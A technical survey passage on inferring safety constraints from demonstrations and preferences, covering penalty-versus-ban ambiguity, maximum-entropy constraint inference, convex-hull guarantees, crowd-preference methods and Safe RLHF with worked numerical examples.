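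Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory on a six-by-six grid. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells give a reward of 0.5 per step, and the expert may spend at most 2% of the discounted time in each of two restricted areas. They inferred rewards from the expert's exact behaviour, once accounting for the limits and once ignoring them. They used either one feature for each of the 20 edge cells, which satisfies the rank condition, or one for each of the 36 cells, which does not. They then planned with each inferred reward and measured the loss per step, in true reward plus entropy, relative to the expert.

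| Inference | Reward features | Loss with the limits in force | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the limits into account | 20 edge cells | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Takes the limits into account | All 36 cells | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | All 36 cells | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where a reward with 36 free values can include a penalty on the restricted areas and so almost matches the expert while the limits apply. When the limits are removed, the penalty remains, and the loss is larger than the 0.5 reward for a rewarded cell. The 20 edge features can't fully express the penalty, so that method performs badly from the start, and an observer would at least see that something is wrong. In the second row, the rank condition fails but the loss is tiny, so violating the condition allows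 large errors but doesn't guarantee them.

More demonstrations help the learner imitate the expert, but they may not make the inferred reward more accurate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed to come close to the expert under the original limits. For 36 features with values up to 1, weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, a loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 23,000 demonstrations. It doesn't apply under other limits. All these results assume that the observer knows the costs and the limits, but an observer of real people would usually have to infer those too.

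### When nobody takes the risky route

Careful people may never cross the hazard, and then no finite hazard weight fits best. A program still has to return a number, which comes from the prior or from the point at which the program stops.

Suppose the observer knows that the progress weight is 1 and sees 100 demonstrations, all following route B or C. If the prior for the hazard weight is a Gaussian centred on zero, the most probable weight depends heavily on the prior's standard deviation. The last column shows what each weight would imply if route A made 12 units of progress instead of 2.

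| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable hazard weight | Probability of taking A if it made 12 units of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | 99.9% |
| 10 | −7.8 | 94.5% |
| 100 | −12.0 | 21% |

Few people could say which of these priors describes their beliefs about how much a stranger minds spills. Without a prior, the estimate depends on when the optimization stops. Gradient ascent that starts from zero and adds the full average gradient at each step reaches −5.3 after 100 steps, −7.6 after 1,000 and −9.9 after 10,000. A programmer who stops when the improvement becomes negligible unintentionally chooses how strongly the robot avoids hazards.

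The same 100 demonstrations also fail to distinguish a penalty from a ban. With a progress weight of 1 and a penalty of 10, the exponentiated rewards of A, B and C are e⁻⁸ = 0.0003, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the operator takes A about once in 11,000 trips. With an outright ban, A has probability zero and the other two are almost unchanged. The probability of the 100 demonstrations under the penalty, divided by their probability under the ban, is

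(1 − 0.00009)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

An observer who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand would still think so. It would take about 33,000 hazard-free demonstrations to make the ban 20 times as probable as the penalty.

If route A instead makes 12 units of progress, its reward under the penalty is 12 − 10 = 2, compared with 1 for B and 0 for C. The robot with the penalty then takes route A 66.5% of the time, while the robot with the ban never takes it. Which robot is right depends on the operator's preferences. If the spill is water, the operator may want the robot to cross it for 12 units of progress, which a ban would prevent. But if the spill is acid, the penalty fails to keep the robot out the first time crossing offers enough progress to outweigh it.

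Unanimous comparisons also do little to distinguish a large penalty from a ban. If the operator prefers B to A in 100 answers out of 100, the likelihood ratio between a penalty of 10 and an infinite one is again about 0.99. Asking about the tempting version of A is more informative, because an operator with a penalty of 10 would prefer it to B 73% of the time. Choosing it even once would rule out a strict ban, but a refusal fits a penalty of 20 as well as it fits a ban. If the operator keeps refusing as A is made more tempting, the lower bound on the penalty rises, but no finite number of refusals can show that the penalty is infinite.

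### Does the difference matter if the behaviour matches?

An engineer might reply that a penalty is good enough if it reproduces safe behaviour. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) make a strong case for this view in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferring a constraint normally requires nested searches for a cost function, a multiplier and a policy. They prove that the multiplier is redundant if every non-negative multiple of a possible cost is also a possible cost, because the search over costs then already includes the cost times its multiplier. Under that condition, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can find the penalty directly.

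They tested the idea on five simulated robots that knew their task reward and had to learn a restriction from demonstrations, usually to stay out of part of the track. Their improved version earned significantly more reward before its first violation than a standard method that keeps the multiplier on all four summary statistics, and it violated the restriction in significantly fewer trials on three of the four. Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier. But it does show that explicit constraints aren't necessary for good imitation on these tasks.

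Even so, Hugessen and colleagues would carry the learned function over to a new task as a constraint, with a new multiplier computed each time, rather than as a fixed penalty. In the two-action example, the cap's multiplier is 0.90 when the reward difference is 2 and 1.90 when it is 3, so no single penalty can replace the cap in both tasks. Computing the new multiplier also requires the limit, which the penalty does not contain. The limit can be inferred from the expert's average cost only if the constraint was active.

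Liu and colleagues give a deterministic example. The shortest route to a goal earns 10 but passes through a particular state, while the next shortest earns 9 and avoids it. An expert always takes the second route. A ban on the state explains this, and so does a penalty of 2, which lowers the shortest route's value to 8. If the second route later earns only 7, a learner that inferred the ban still avoids the state, but one that inferred the penalty goes through it, because that route is still worth 8.

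In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learning a constraint with learning a penalty, which they call a reward correction. Learning a penalty needs fewer samples, and their bounds for the two differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ = 0.9. But in a new environment, changes in the rewards or transition probabilities can offset the correction and lead the learner into unsafe behaviour. They prove that a transferred cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share.

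A learned constraint can fail to transfer too. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods of this kind approximate the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the set of failure states. The set they approximate depends on the dynamics. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared. Careful drivers at that speed never get closer than 25 metres to a wall, so the inferred constraint forbids getting closer. On ice, where the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 200 metres. A car 100 metres from the wall at the same speed would satisfy the old constraint but still crash. The paper suggests learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics, as inverse reinforcement learning often does for rewards.

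Observing experts under changed circumstances can also help distinguish a constraint from a penalty. If the second action's reward rises by 1, an expert with the cap still chooses it 75% of the time, while an expert with the penalty now chooses it 89% of the time, so a few dozen further choices would usually tell them apart. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest learning from several experts who face different transition probabilities and constraints.

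*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. The learner first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for transfer. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. But the paper's expert follows no constraints, so its guarantees do not cover someone whose behaviour stays the same across environments because of a constraint.

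## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrations can look the same whether a person avoids an action because a constraint forbids it or because its reward is low, so telling the two apart requires an assumption beyond the data. The most common assumption is that the observer already knows the reward. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) take the reward as given in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* because it is hard to tell whether a person is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. The observer can then attribute any behaviour that the reward does not explain to a constraint.

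Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a rule. Their method looks for trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator did not choose them, each must break some constraint, so the unsafe region must include part of each trajectory and no part of any demonstration. Many regions usually meet this requirement, and Scobee and Sastry proposed a way to rank them.

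### Removing trajectories from the partition function

Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum-entropy formula with a known reward R. Let C be a set of forbidden states, actions or features. A trajectory that breaks C has probability zero, and any other trajectory has probability

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) sums over the permitted trajectories only. The numerator does not depend on C, so a ban can make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking Z. The best ban removes as much of Z as possible without removing a demonstration. In other words, the method forbids what the unconstrained model most expected and nobody did.

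Suppose someone watching the three-route robot assumes that the operator values progress at 1 per unit and cares about nothing else. The observer then sees route B (around the hazard) seven times and route C (staying put) three times.

| Route | Exponentiated reward | Probability without a ban | Probability with hazards forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.39 | 66.5% | 0% |
| B | 2.72 | 24.5% | 73.1% |
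| C | 1.00 | 9.0% | 26.9% |

Forbidding hazards reduces Z from 11.11 to 3.72. Each demonstration becomes 2.99 times as probable, and the ten together become about 57,000 times as probable. But if the operator had taken route A even once, the ban would have given that demonstration zero probability, and the method would have rejected the ban.

If the method could combine bans freely, the best explanation would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one ban at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, choosing whichever removes the most remaining probability. They prove that the chosen bans remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

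The search stops when the next ban would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by less than a threshold. That reduction equals log(Z before / Z after), which is 1.09 for the hazard ban. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests, so a ban had to remove at least 9.5% of the current model's probability. They did not base the stopping rule on the likelihood of the whole data set because that depends on the number of demonstrations.

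On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method correctly identified forbidden features, actions and states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. That move led away from the goal, so demonstrators would rarely have made it even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

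Scobee and Sastry also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They first inferred a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so differences in the volunteers' paths suggested that something in the room had changed. The method found the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered, and wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden.

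Learning the reward before the constraint appears is sensible but not always possible, and errors in an assumed reward lead the method to infer false constraints. If the robot's operator wants it to stay put and always chooses C, an observer who assumes that progress is valuable will infer that A is forbidden, and then B. An operator who merely dislikes hazards will also seem to follow a ban, because the method can represent the avoidance only as a constraint.

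The formula also inherits the 2008 model's error about luck when outcomes are random. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy. They tested the change on a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring square instead of making its chosen move. As these random moves became more frequent, their method lost a little reward and violated slightly more constraints, while methods based on ordinary entropy failed.

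### Neural networks and posteriors over constraints

Checking bans one by one is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network instead. It gives each state and action a score m(s, a) between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and the scores multiply the trajectory's weight:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) × Πₜ m(sₜ, aₜ).

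Training raises the scores along the demonstrations and lowers them for behavior that the model produces but the demonstrators do not. An extra term penalizes low scores in general, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

Multiplying by m has the same effect as adding log m to the reward, so a score of 0.01 is equivalent to a penalty of 4.6. A low score and the equivalent penalty therefore give the same likelihood, and only a score of exactly zero is a ban. The scores act as a constraint at another stage, when the program trains a policy and keeps 1 − m below a limit.

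Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) adapted Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer a distribution over possible constraints, because a single set of bans doesn't show how strong the evidence is for each. Suppose the observer of the robot has seen only three demonstrations, all of route B. Scobee and Sastry's method forbids hazards and then also forbids staying put. With the Bayesian method, an observer who starts with equal probabilities for no ban, each ban alone and both together ends with a posterior probability of 98% for the hazard ban but only 72% for the ban on staying put. A cautious designer might enforce the hazard ban and ask about the ban on staying put.

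Baert and colleagues say that this Bayesian method represents constraints as a set of discrete states, which prevents it from scaling to continuous tasks. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) developed a version for larger problems, in which a network outputs a probability distribution over the score of each state and action. Training balances fitting the demonstrations against staying close to a prior.

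They compared it with Malik and colleagues' method and with an adversarial method that adds the logarithm of a learned score to the reward as a penalty. The tests used five simulated robots with limits on their position, and a motorway simulation built from recorded traffic. The table shows how often the trained policies broke the true constraint.

| Task | Adversarial penalty | Malik and colleagues | Distribution over scores |
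|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed limit | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, minimum distance | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The method that learns a distribution broke the constraint less often than Malik and colleagues' method in six of the seven tasks, and earned more reward before a violation in five. Liu and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the policy has to satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution. The adversarial method had low violation rates on the motorway, but these are less impressive because it also earned by far the lowest rewards there. None of the methods is safe enough to rely on, even though the experts were programs that Liu and colleagues had trained to respect the constraints.

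### Limits that hold on average

The operator's original ten choices included one trip through the hazard, which rules out a ban but fits a limit of 0.1 hazards per trip. Gaurav and colleagues infer limits of this kind, again with a known reward. Their method alternates between finding the best policy under the current cost function and changing the cost function to maximize the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. They fix the limit in advance. This doesn't restrict which constraints the method can infer, because doubling both the cost and the limit leaves the constraint the same.

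In theory the alternation converges to the expert's behaviour, but the practical version replaces the second step with an easier one that doesn't guarantee this. On two small grids and two cart-pole balancing tasks, the practical version recovered the constraint with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08. Malik and colleagues' method had errors of 0.11 to 0.27 on the same tasks, although Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that Malik's method may need more careful tuning for each constraint. Gaurav and colleagues also expect that if the expert makes mistakes, their method will infer a constraint under which the mistakes look optimal.

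### Several tasks with one constraint

Constraints inferred from one task tend to be too broad. Under a maximum-entropy model, people have some probability of visiting every place, so each place they never visit is at least weak evidence that it is forbidden. But someone making toast has no reason to open the dishwasher, even if opening it is allowed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment to identify places people avoid whatever the task.

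One method of inferring constraints applies when the observer knows the reward for each task and all the tasks share one constraint. The program finds the best policy for each task under the current cost function, then adjusts the cost function to distinguish the policies from the demonstrations across all tasks. Each task has its own multiplier on the cost, so the penalty can be heavier in tasks where violating the constraint would earn more reward, without changing the constraint itself.

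To identify the constraint completely, this approach needs as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves would require 400, each optimal and right at the constraint's limit. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones, a learner that has observed enough tasks will, on average, perform nearly as well and as safely as the expert, though it could still seriously violate the constraint in an individual task.

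The main test put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The ten tasks each had a different combination of start and goal. From one task alone, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Inferring ten constraints separately and combining them did not solve the problem, but learning one constraint from all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. The resulting policies matched the experts' rewards and constraint violations. Because the demonstrations came from the same ten tasks, the experiment tested whether the method could recover the constraint, not whether the constraint would work on new tasks.

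### The convex hull of safe behaviour

Drivers differ in their destinations and preferred speeds, and an observer rarely knows their rewards. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints without knowing the rewards by assuming that every demonstrated policy is safe. They also assume that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. If wⱼ holds the unknown weights of cost j and bⱼ is its unknown limit, a policy π with average feature counts μ(π) is safe when wⱼ·μ(π) ≤ bⱼ for every j.

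Now take any policy whose average feature counts are a mixture of those of the demonstrated policies, μ(π) = Σ λᵢμ(πᵢ), where the λᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. Its cost is

wⱼ·μ(π) = Σ λᵢ(wⱼ·μ(πᵢ)) ≤ Σ λᵢbⱼ = bⱼ,

so it is safe too. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations. The proof does not use the demonstrators' rewards, and the demonstrators need not be good at their tasks. It does not use the transition probabilities either, so the result still holds in a new environment if the costs, limits and features stay the same.

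Suppose one operator always sends the robot by route B, another always leaves it where it is, and a third makes the same ten choices as before. Their averages for progress and hazards are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.1), which form the corners of a triangle. A policy with averages of (0.7, 0.05) lies inside the triangle and is safe, although nobody demonstrated it. Taking route A 10% of the time and route B 90% gives (1.1, 0.1), which lies outside it.

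If the only real constraint is 0.1 hazards per trip, that last policy is safe and the method gives up some progress by excluding it. However, the operators might also share a limit of 1 unit of progress per trip, perhaps because of a speed restriction, and the demonstrations would look the same. Lindner and colleagues proved that for every policy outside the hull, there are constraints that make it unsafe and under which every demonstration is optimal for some reward. A method that guarantees safety from these assumptions alone therefore cannot allow any policy outside the hull. The hull grows as more people with different aims provide demonstrations, and the expected loss from excluding safe policies shrinks to zero if future tasks resemble the demonstrated ones.

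Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted in this way can only repeat what it has seen, so it may do very badly on a new task. The objection is strongest when each state-action pair has its own feature, because every permitted policy then visits those pairs exactly as often as some mixture of the demonstrations does. With only a few features, quite different behaviour can have the same feature averages, but the safety guarantee then holds only if the features include everything that matters for safety.

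Lindner and colleagues tested their method on ten-by-ten grids and on a simulated car at a crossroads. On the grids it consistently produced safe policies, even when the goals or transition probabilities changed. Three methods that inferred penalties by inverse reinforcement learning did not, although one of them was given the true rewards. At the crossroads, the program learned from demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. It remained safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. When it could not find a policy inside the hull, it used a default controller that stops before the junction and earns no reward. The cars with inferred penalties usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and did not keep safe distances, and they violated constraints substantially more often after the reward changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that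 this increase occurred because the penalty was no longer the right size.

### Experts who want different things

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the rewards as well as the constraint. It assumes a known number of expert types, each with its own reward weights, and that all of them avoid the same forbidden states. The observer does not know which expert produced which demonstration.

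The program first estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each type. It then updates each type's weights with the maximum-entropy gradient, counting each demonstration in proportion to that probability. Finally, it forbids unvisited states one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do, if doing so makes the full set of demonstrations sufficiently more probable. The program repeats these steps.

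In one test, ten demonstrations came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program inferred both preferences and the ban on water, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error for the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' method.

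Separating the types of expert explains little of this advantage. When the program treated all the demonstrations as coming from one type, the error averaged 0.027 over 50 runs, compared with 0.023 for two types, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The program also gave water a negative weight for both experts. Once every water square is forbidden, that weight has no effect on the likelihood, so the demonstrations alone don't show whether the experts disliked water or could not enter it. The program's answer depends on its threshold for adding a ban, and the paper warns that a low threshold can forbid squares that the experts merely disliked.

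### Do constraints need their own method?

To match a dedicated constraint method with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, Hugessen and colleagues proposed three main changes that make training more stable:

- The network that outputs the costs keeps them mostly positive, and training pulls them towards zero on the demonstrations.
- The program estimates future reward and future cost separately, because the reward is fixed while the cost keeps changing.
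- It periodically resets the last layer of its networks, so that what it learned before the cost took shape does not hold it back.

Baert and colleagues argued that inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable for inferring constraints. A place may be unvisited because it is forbidden or because it offers little reward, and an ordinary inferred reward does not distinguish the two. Hugessen and colleagues largely avoid this objection by assuming that the task reward is known, so a low task reward can explain some of the unvisited places without a constraint.

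Hugessen and colleagues tested their version on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Four of them move more easily in one direction, and the constraint stops them from going far that way. The fifth balances a pendulum and earns more reward on the left, where the constraint limits how far it can go. The benchmark trains a policy with the inferred constraint, then measures how often the policy breaks the true constraint and how much reward it collects before that. The robot, the reward and the limit are the same as in the demonstrations, so the benchmark does not test transfer, where a penalty and a constraint differ.

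Baert and colleagues tested transfer by inferring a cost function from the ant robot's demonstrations, then using it to train an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward. Their method did slightly better than Malik and colleagues', and both did far better than the adversarial penalty. The method that learns a distribution over scores had beaten Malik and colleagues' method on most of the original benchmark, but it did much worse than theirs on both new robots.

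## Separating task goals from safety in preference data

A person's choice between two trajectories shows which has the higher total reward, and repeated choices show roughly how large the difference is. Neither shows how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from safety. Suppose the robot's operator prefers route B (around the hazard) to route A (through it) 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, B's total reward is then higher by 2, and every row of this table is equally consistent with that difference.

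| Progress weight | Hazard weight | Prefers B to A | Prefers B to C (staying put) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | −2 | 88% | 50% |
| −2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |

The operator in the last row doesn't mind hazards but dislikes progress. We can tell the three operators apart by asking each one "B or C?", because the answer depends only on the progress weight. With one person and a short list of known features, a few such questions are enough to separate the weights. But a neural-network reward has no list of features to hold constant, and most recorded trajectories differ in many ways at once.

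Distinguishing a penalty from a ban requires a question that makes the hazardous option more tempting, such as the earlier one in which A makes 12 units of progress. An operator with a hazard penalty of 10 would choose A over B 73% of the time, and one with a ban never would, so three refusals in a row multiply the odds of a ban relative to that penalty by 51. But the questioner must know in advance which feature might be off limits and what would tempt the operator to accept it.

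### Different goals, shared limits

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, look for safety in what people have in common. Users may want a robot to go to different places, but they probably all want it to avoid the same dangers. The reward of a user with a hidden goal z is

R(s, a, z) = R_user(s, a, z) + R_share(s, a),

where R_share is −K for an unsafe step and zero for any other. Each user answers "which is better?" on the basis of the total. The learner sees the answers but not the goals or the list of unsafe steps. It then gets a new task, with a reward that ignores safety, and has to do the task safely.

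The obvious approach is to fit one reward to everybody's answers and add it to the reward for the new task. Lin and Brown prove two theorems about that single fitted reward, both for unlimited data. According to the first, it ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if

K > 2L × max |R_user|,

where L is the number of steps in a trajectory. Two trajectories can differ in user reward by at most the right-hand side, and one unsafe step costs K, so no goal can make up for a violation. All users therefore prefer the safe trajectory, and the fitted reward agrees with them.

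The second theorem is less encouraging. When users disagree, a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks trajectories by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a trajectory would win against all the others, averaged over the users. If one user supplies a large enough share of the data, the fitted ranking becomes exactly that user's ranking. A share above

(n − 1) / (n + m)

is always enough, where n is the number of trajectories and m is the smallest number that this user places between any two trajectories whose order is in dispute. With 100 trajectories and m = 20, the threshold is 82.5%.

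Suppose one operator ranks the routes B, C, A and another, who would rather the robot stayed where it was, ranks them C, B, A. The fitted reward always puts A last, as the first theorem guarantees. But if the first operator supplies more than half of the comparisons, the fitted reward also puts B above C. If a designer added this reward to a new task to keep the robot away from hazards, it would also favor moving, even if the task required the robot to wait. The designer must also decide how heavily to weight the fitted reward, since a ranking doesn't determine how large a penalty has to be to outweigh the new task's reward.

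Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their program receives comparisons grouped by user into sets of 16. A neural network compresses each set into four numbers that represent the user's goal, and the program learns a way of behaving, called a skill, for each value of those numbers. For a new task, it trains only a controller that chooses a skill at every step to maximise the task's reward. If no skill ever takes an unsafe step, no sequence of skills does. For imperfect skills, Lin and Brown's bound on the number of violations rises with the number of skills combined and falls as K grows.

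One version, Safe-VPL, fits a reward for each inferred goal and trains the skills on that reward. The other, Safe-CPL, learns the skills directly from the comparisons, assuming that people judge by regret.

### The six simulated environments

In three of the environments, a ball must reach a target among hazardous areas, run at a set speed without crossing the lines on either side, or circle a point at a set speed within similar lines. In the other three, an ant, a swimmer and a half-cheetah must each move in a set direction without exceeding a speed limit. A program answered the comparisons on behalf of users with two or four different goals. The new tasks included goals that none of these users had, except for the half-cheetah, which can only go forwards or backwards.

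The table shows averages over the six environments when the learner trained on recorded data. A reward of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches a method that knows the true safety rule. A cost of 1 matches a policy trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Fitted reward from safety-only labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Fitted reward from mixed labels, equal weighting | 0.82 | 0.05 |
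| Safe-VPL (mixed labels) | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL (mixed labels) | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The second and third methods have similar training procedures and differ mainly in their labels, so the gap between them is a fair measure of the harm from mixing labels. Mixed labels led to no violations and no loss of reward in the running and circling tasks, but the reward fell to 0.44 for the half-cheetah, whose users wanted it to go in opposite directions. The skill-based methods recovered about half of the average loss, though they weren't better on every task. When the ball had to reach a target among hazards, Safe-VPL had a cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the mixed fitted reward.

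Lin and Brown then used ten times as many comparisons for one goal as for each of the others. The figures for the mixed fitted reward are averages over ten weightings.

| Method | Reward, balanced data | Cost, balanced data | Reward, imbalanced data | Cost, imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward from mixed labels | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
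| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The first row includes weightings that a careful designer would reject, so it understates how well the fitted reward can perform. But finding a good weighting requires measuring violations, and the method is meant for people who have no way to measure them. When the fitted reward had most of the weight, the policies were safe on every task but did well only on tasks close to the majority's goal, as the second theorem suggests.

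A small language test gave a similar result. The learner chose between two short replies about pets, and in half of the test cases one reply contained something harmful. When trained on the task reward alone, it chose the harmful reply in 24% of all cases and had a task score of 0.95. The skill-based method never chose a harmful reply and scored 0.75. If the harmful reply ranks higher in half of the cases that contain one, a perfectly safe learner can score at most 0.75.

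The method can separate safety from goals because users differ in their goals but not in what they avoid, and because the learner knows which answers came from the same user. Meeting both conditions takes a lot of data, and the balanced tests used 80,000 simulated comparisons per goal. Policies were less safe when each user supplied fewer comparisons, because a user who compares two unsafe trajectories seems to approve of the less unsafe one. The method also can't distinguish a safety rule from any other shared habit, so if every user disliked left turns, the skills would avoid them.

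The experiments don't meet the condition of the first theorem either. In the running task, the user reward can reach 1 per step and each compared fragment has 64 steps, so K would have to exceed 128. Lin and Brown used a K of 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the simulated robots to explore. The policies were still safe, perhaps because unsafe fragments often contain many violations. When some of the answers were flipped at random, the policies became less safe but task performance hardly changed. All the preferences were simulated, and Lin and Brown say it is still unknown whether real people's answers share a safety structure of this kind.

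Limits on total cost are harder to transfer than bans. Suppose the limit is 1, and one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step while another incurs a cost of 1 at the second. Each skill stays within the limit, but a controller that switches from the first to the second after the first step incurs a total cost of 2. Keeping the same skill for longer reduces this problem but gives the controller fewer ways to solve the task.

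### Asking about help and harm separately

A more direct solution is to ask annotators about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did for pairs of language-model responses in *Safe RLHF*. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. If asked only which response is better, each annotator would have to decide how to weigh the two. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about harmlessness, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference.

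The helpfulness answers train a reward model R with the usual Bradley–Terry likelihood, and the harmlessness answers train a cost model C in the same way. Comparisons leave the zero point of C open, so annotators also label each response safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues treat this label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary, whose cost is zero:

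P(y is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C(x, y))).

The aim was to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. Training alternates between two updates. One improves the language model on R − λC, and the other raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is too high and lowers it when there is room to spare. They applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and human evaluators found the result more helpful and less harmful. It also balanced the two aims better than a fixed weighting did.

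Limiting the average cost is a much weaker requirement than the original one. Nine responses with a cost of −3 and one with +20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one of the ten is very harmful.

Separate labels also lose information about how much risk annotators would accept in exchange for help. An overall preference for a slightly risky but very helpful response is evidence of that tradeoff. Separate rankings of helpfulness and safety don't show it, so the developer sets the tradeoff by choosing d and defining "unsafe", rather than inferring it from annotators' choices. This may be appropriate for safety rules, which organisations often want to set centrally.

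*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) partially tests separate labels by applying both single and separate labels to the same questions and answers. The model trained on separate labels was significantly better on both measures. However, its training also used a cost model and a constraint, while the other model used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

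Later methods mostly keep the extra labels and change the steps that follow. Alternating updates can make the model oscillate, which is a problem because developers deploy the last version. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies both updates to stabilise that version. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interactions of any length and proves that training converges. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation.

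The variant that requires the least annotation uses only one overall preference per pair and a safety label for each response. *BSO* (2026) describes one such method, SafeDPO, which reverses any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one before training begins. The safe response is then labeled as preferred no matter how much more helpful the unsafe one was, so the training data no longer contain cases where an annotator chose helpfulness over safety.

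### Where zero is

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test before release. The method trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then measures the cost of its responses to held-out prompts. The model passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to an earlier model.

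Suppose the limit is zero and the measured costs average −0.2, with a standard deviation of 2. With 400 test responses, the 95% upper bound is −0.2 + 1.65 × 2/√400 = −0.04, and the model passes. With 100 responses, the bound is +0.13, and the same model fails. In tests on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability.

The guarantee applies to the fitted cost, so it is only as good as the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also leave out the terms that used the safe and unsafe labels and fit the cost to comparisons alone. Comparisons don't determine which cost should count as zero. The test can show with confidence that the average cost is below a threshold, but what that threshold means has to be established from something other than the comparisons.

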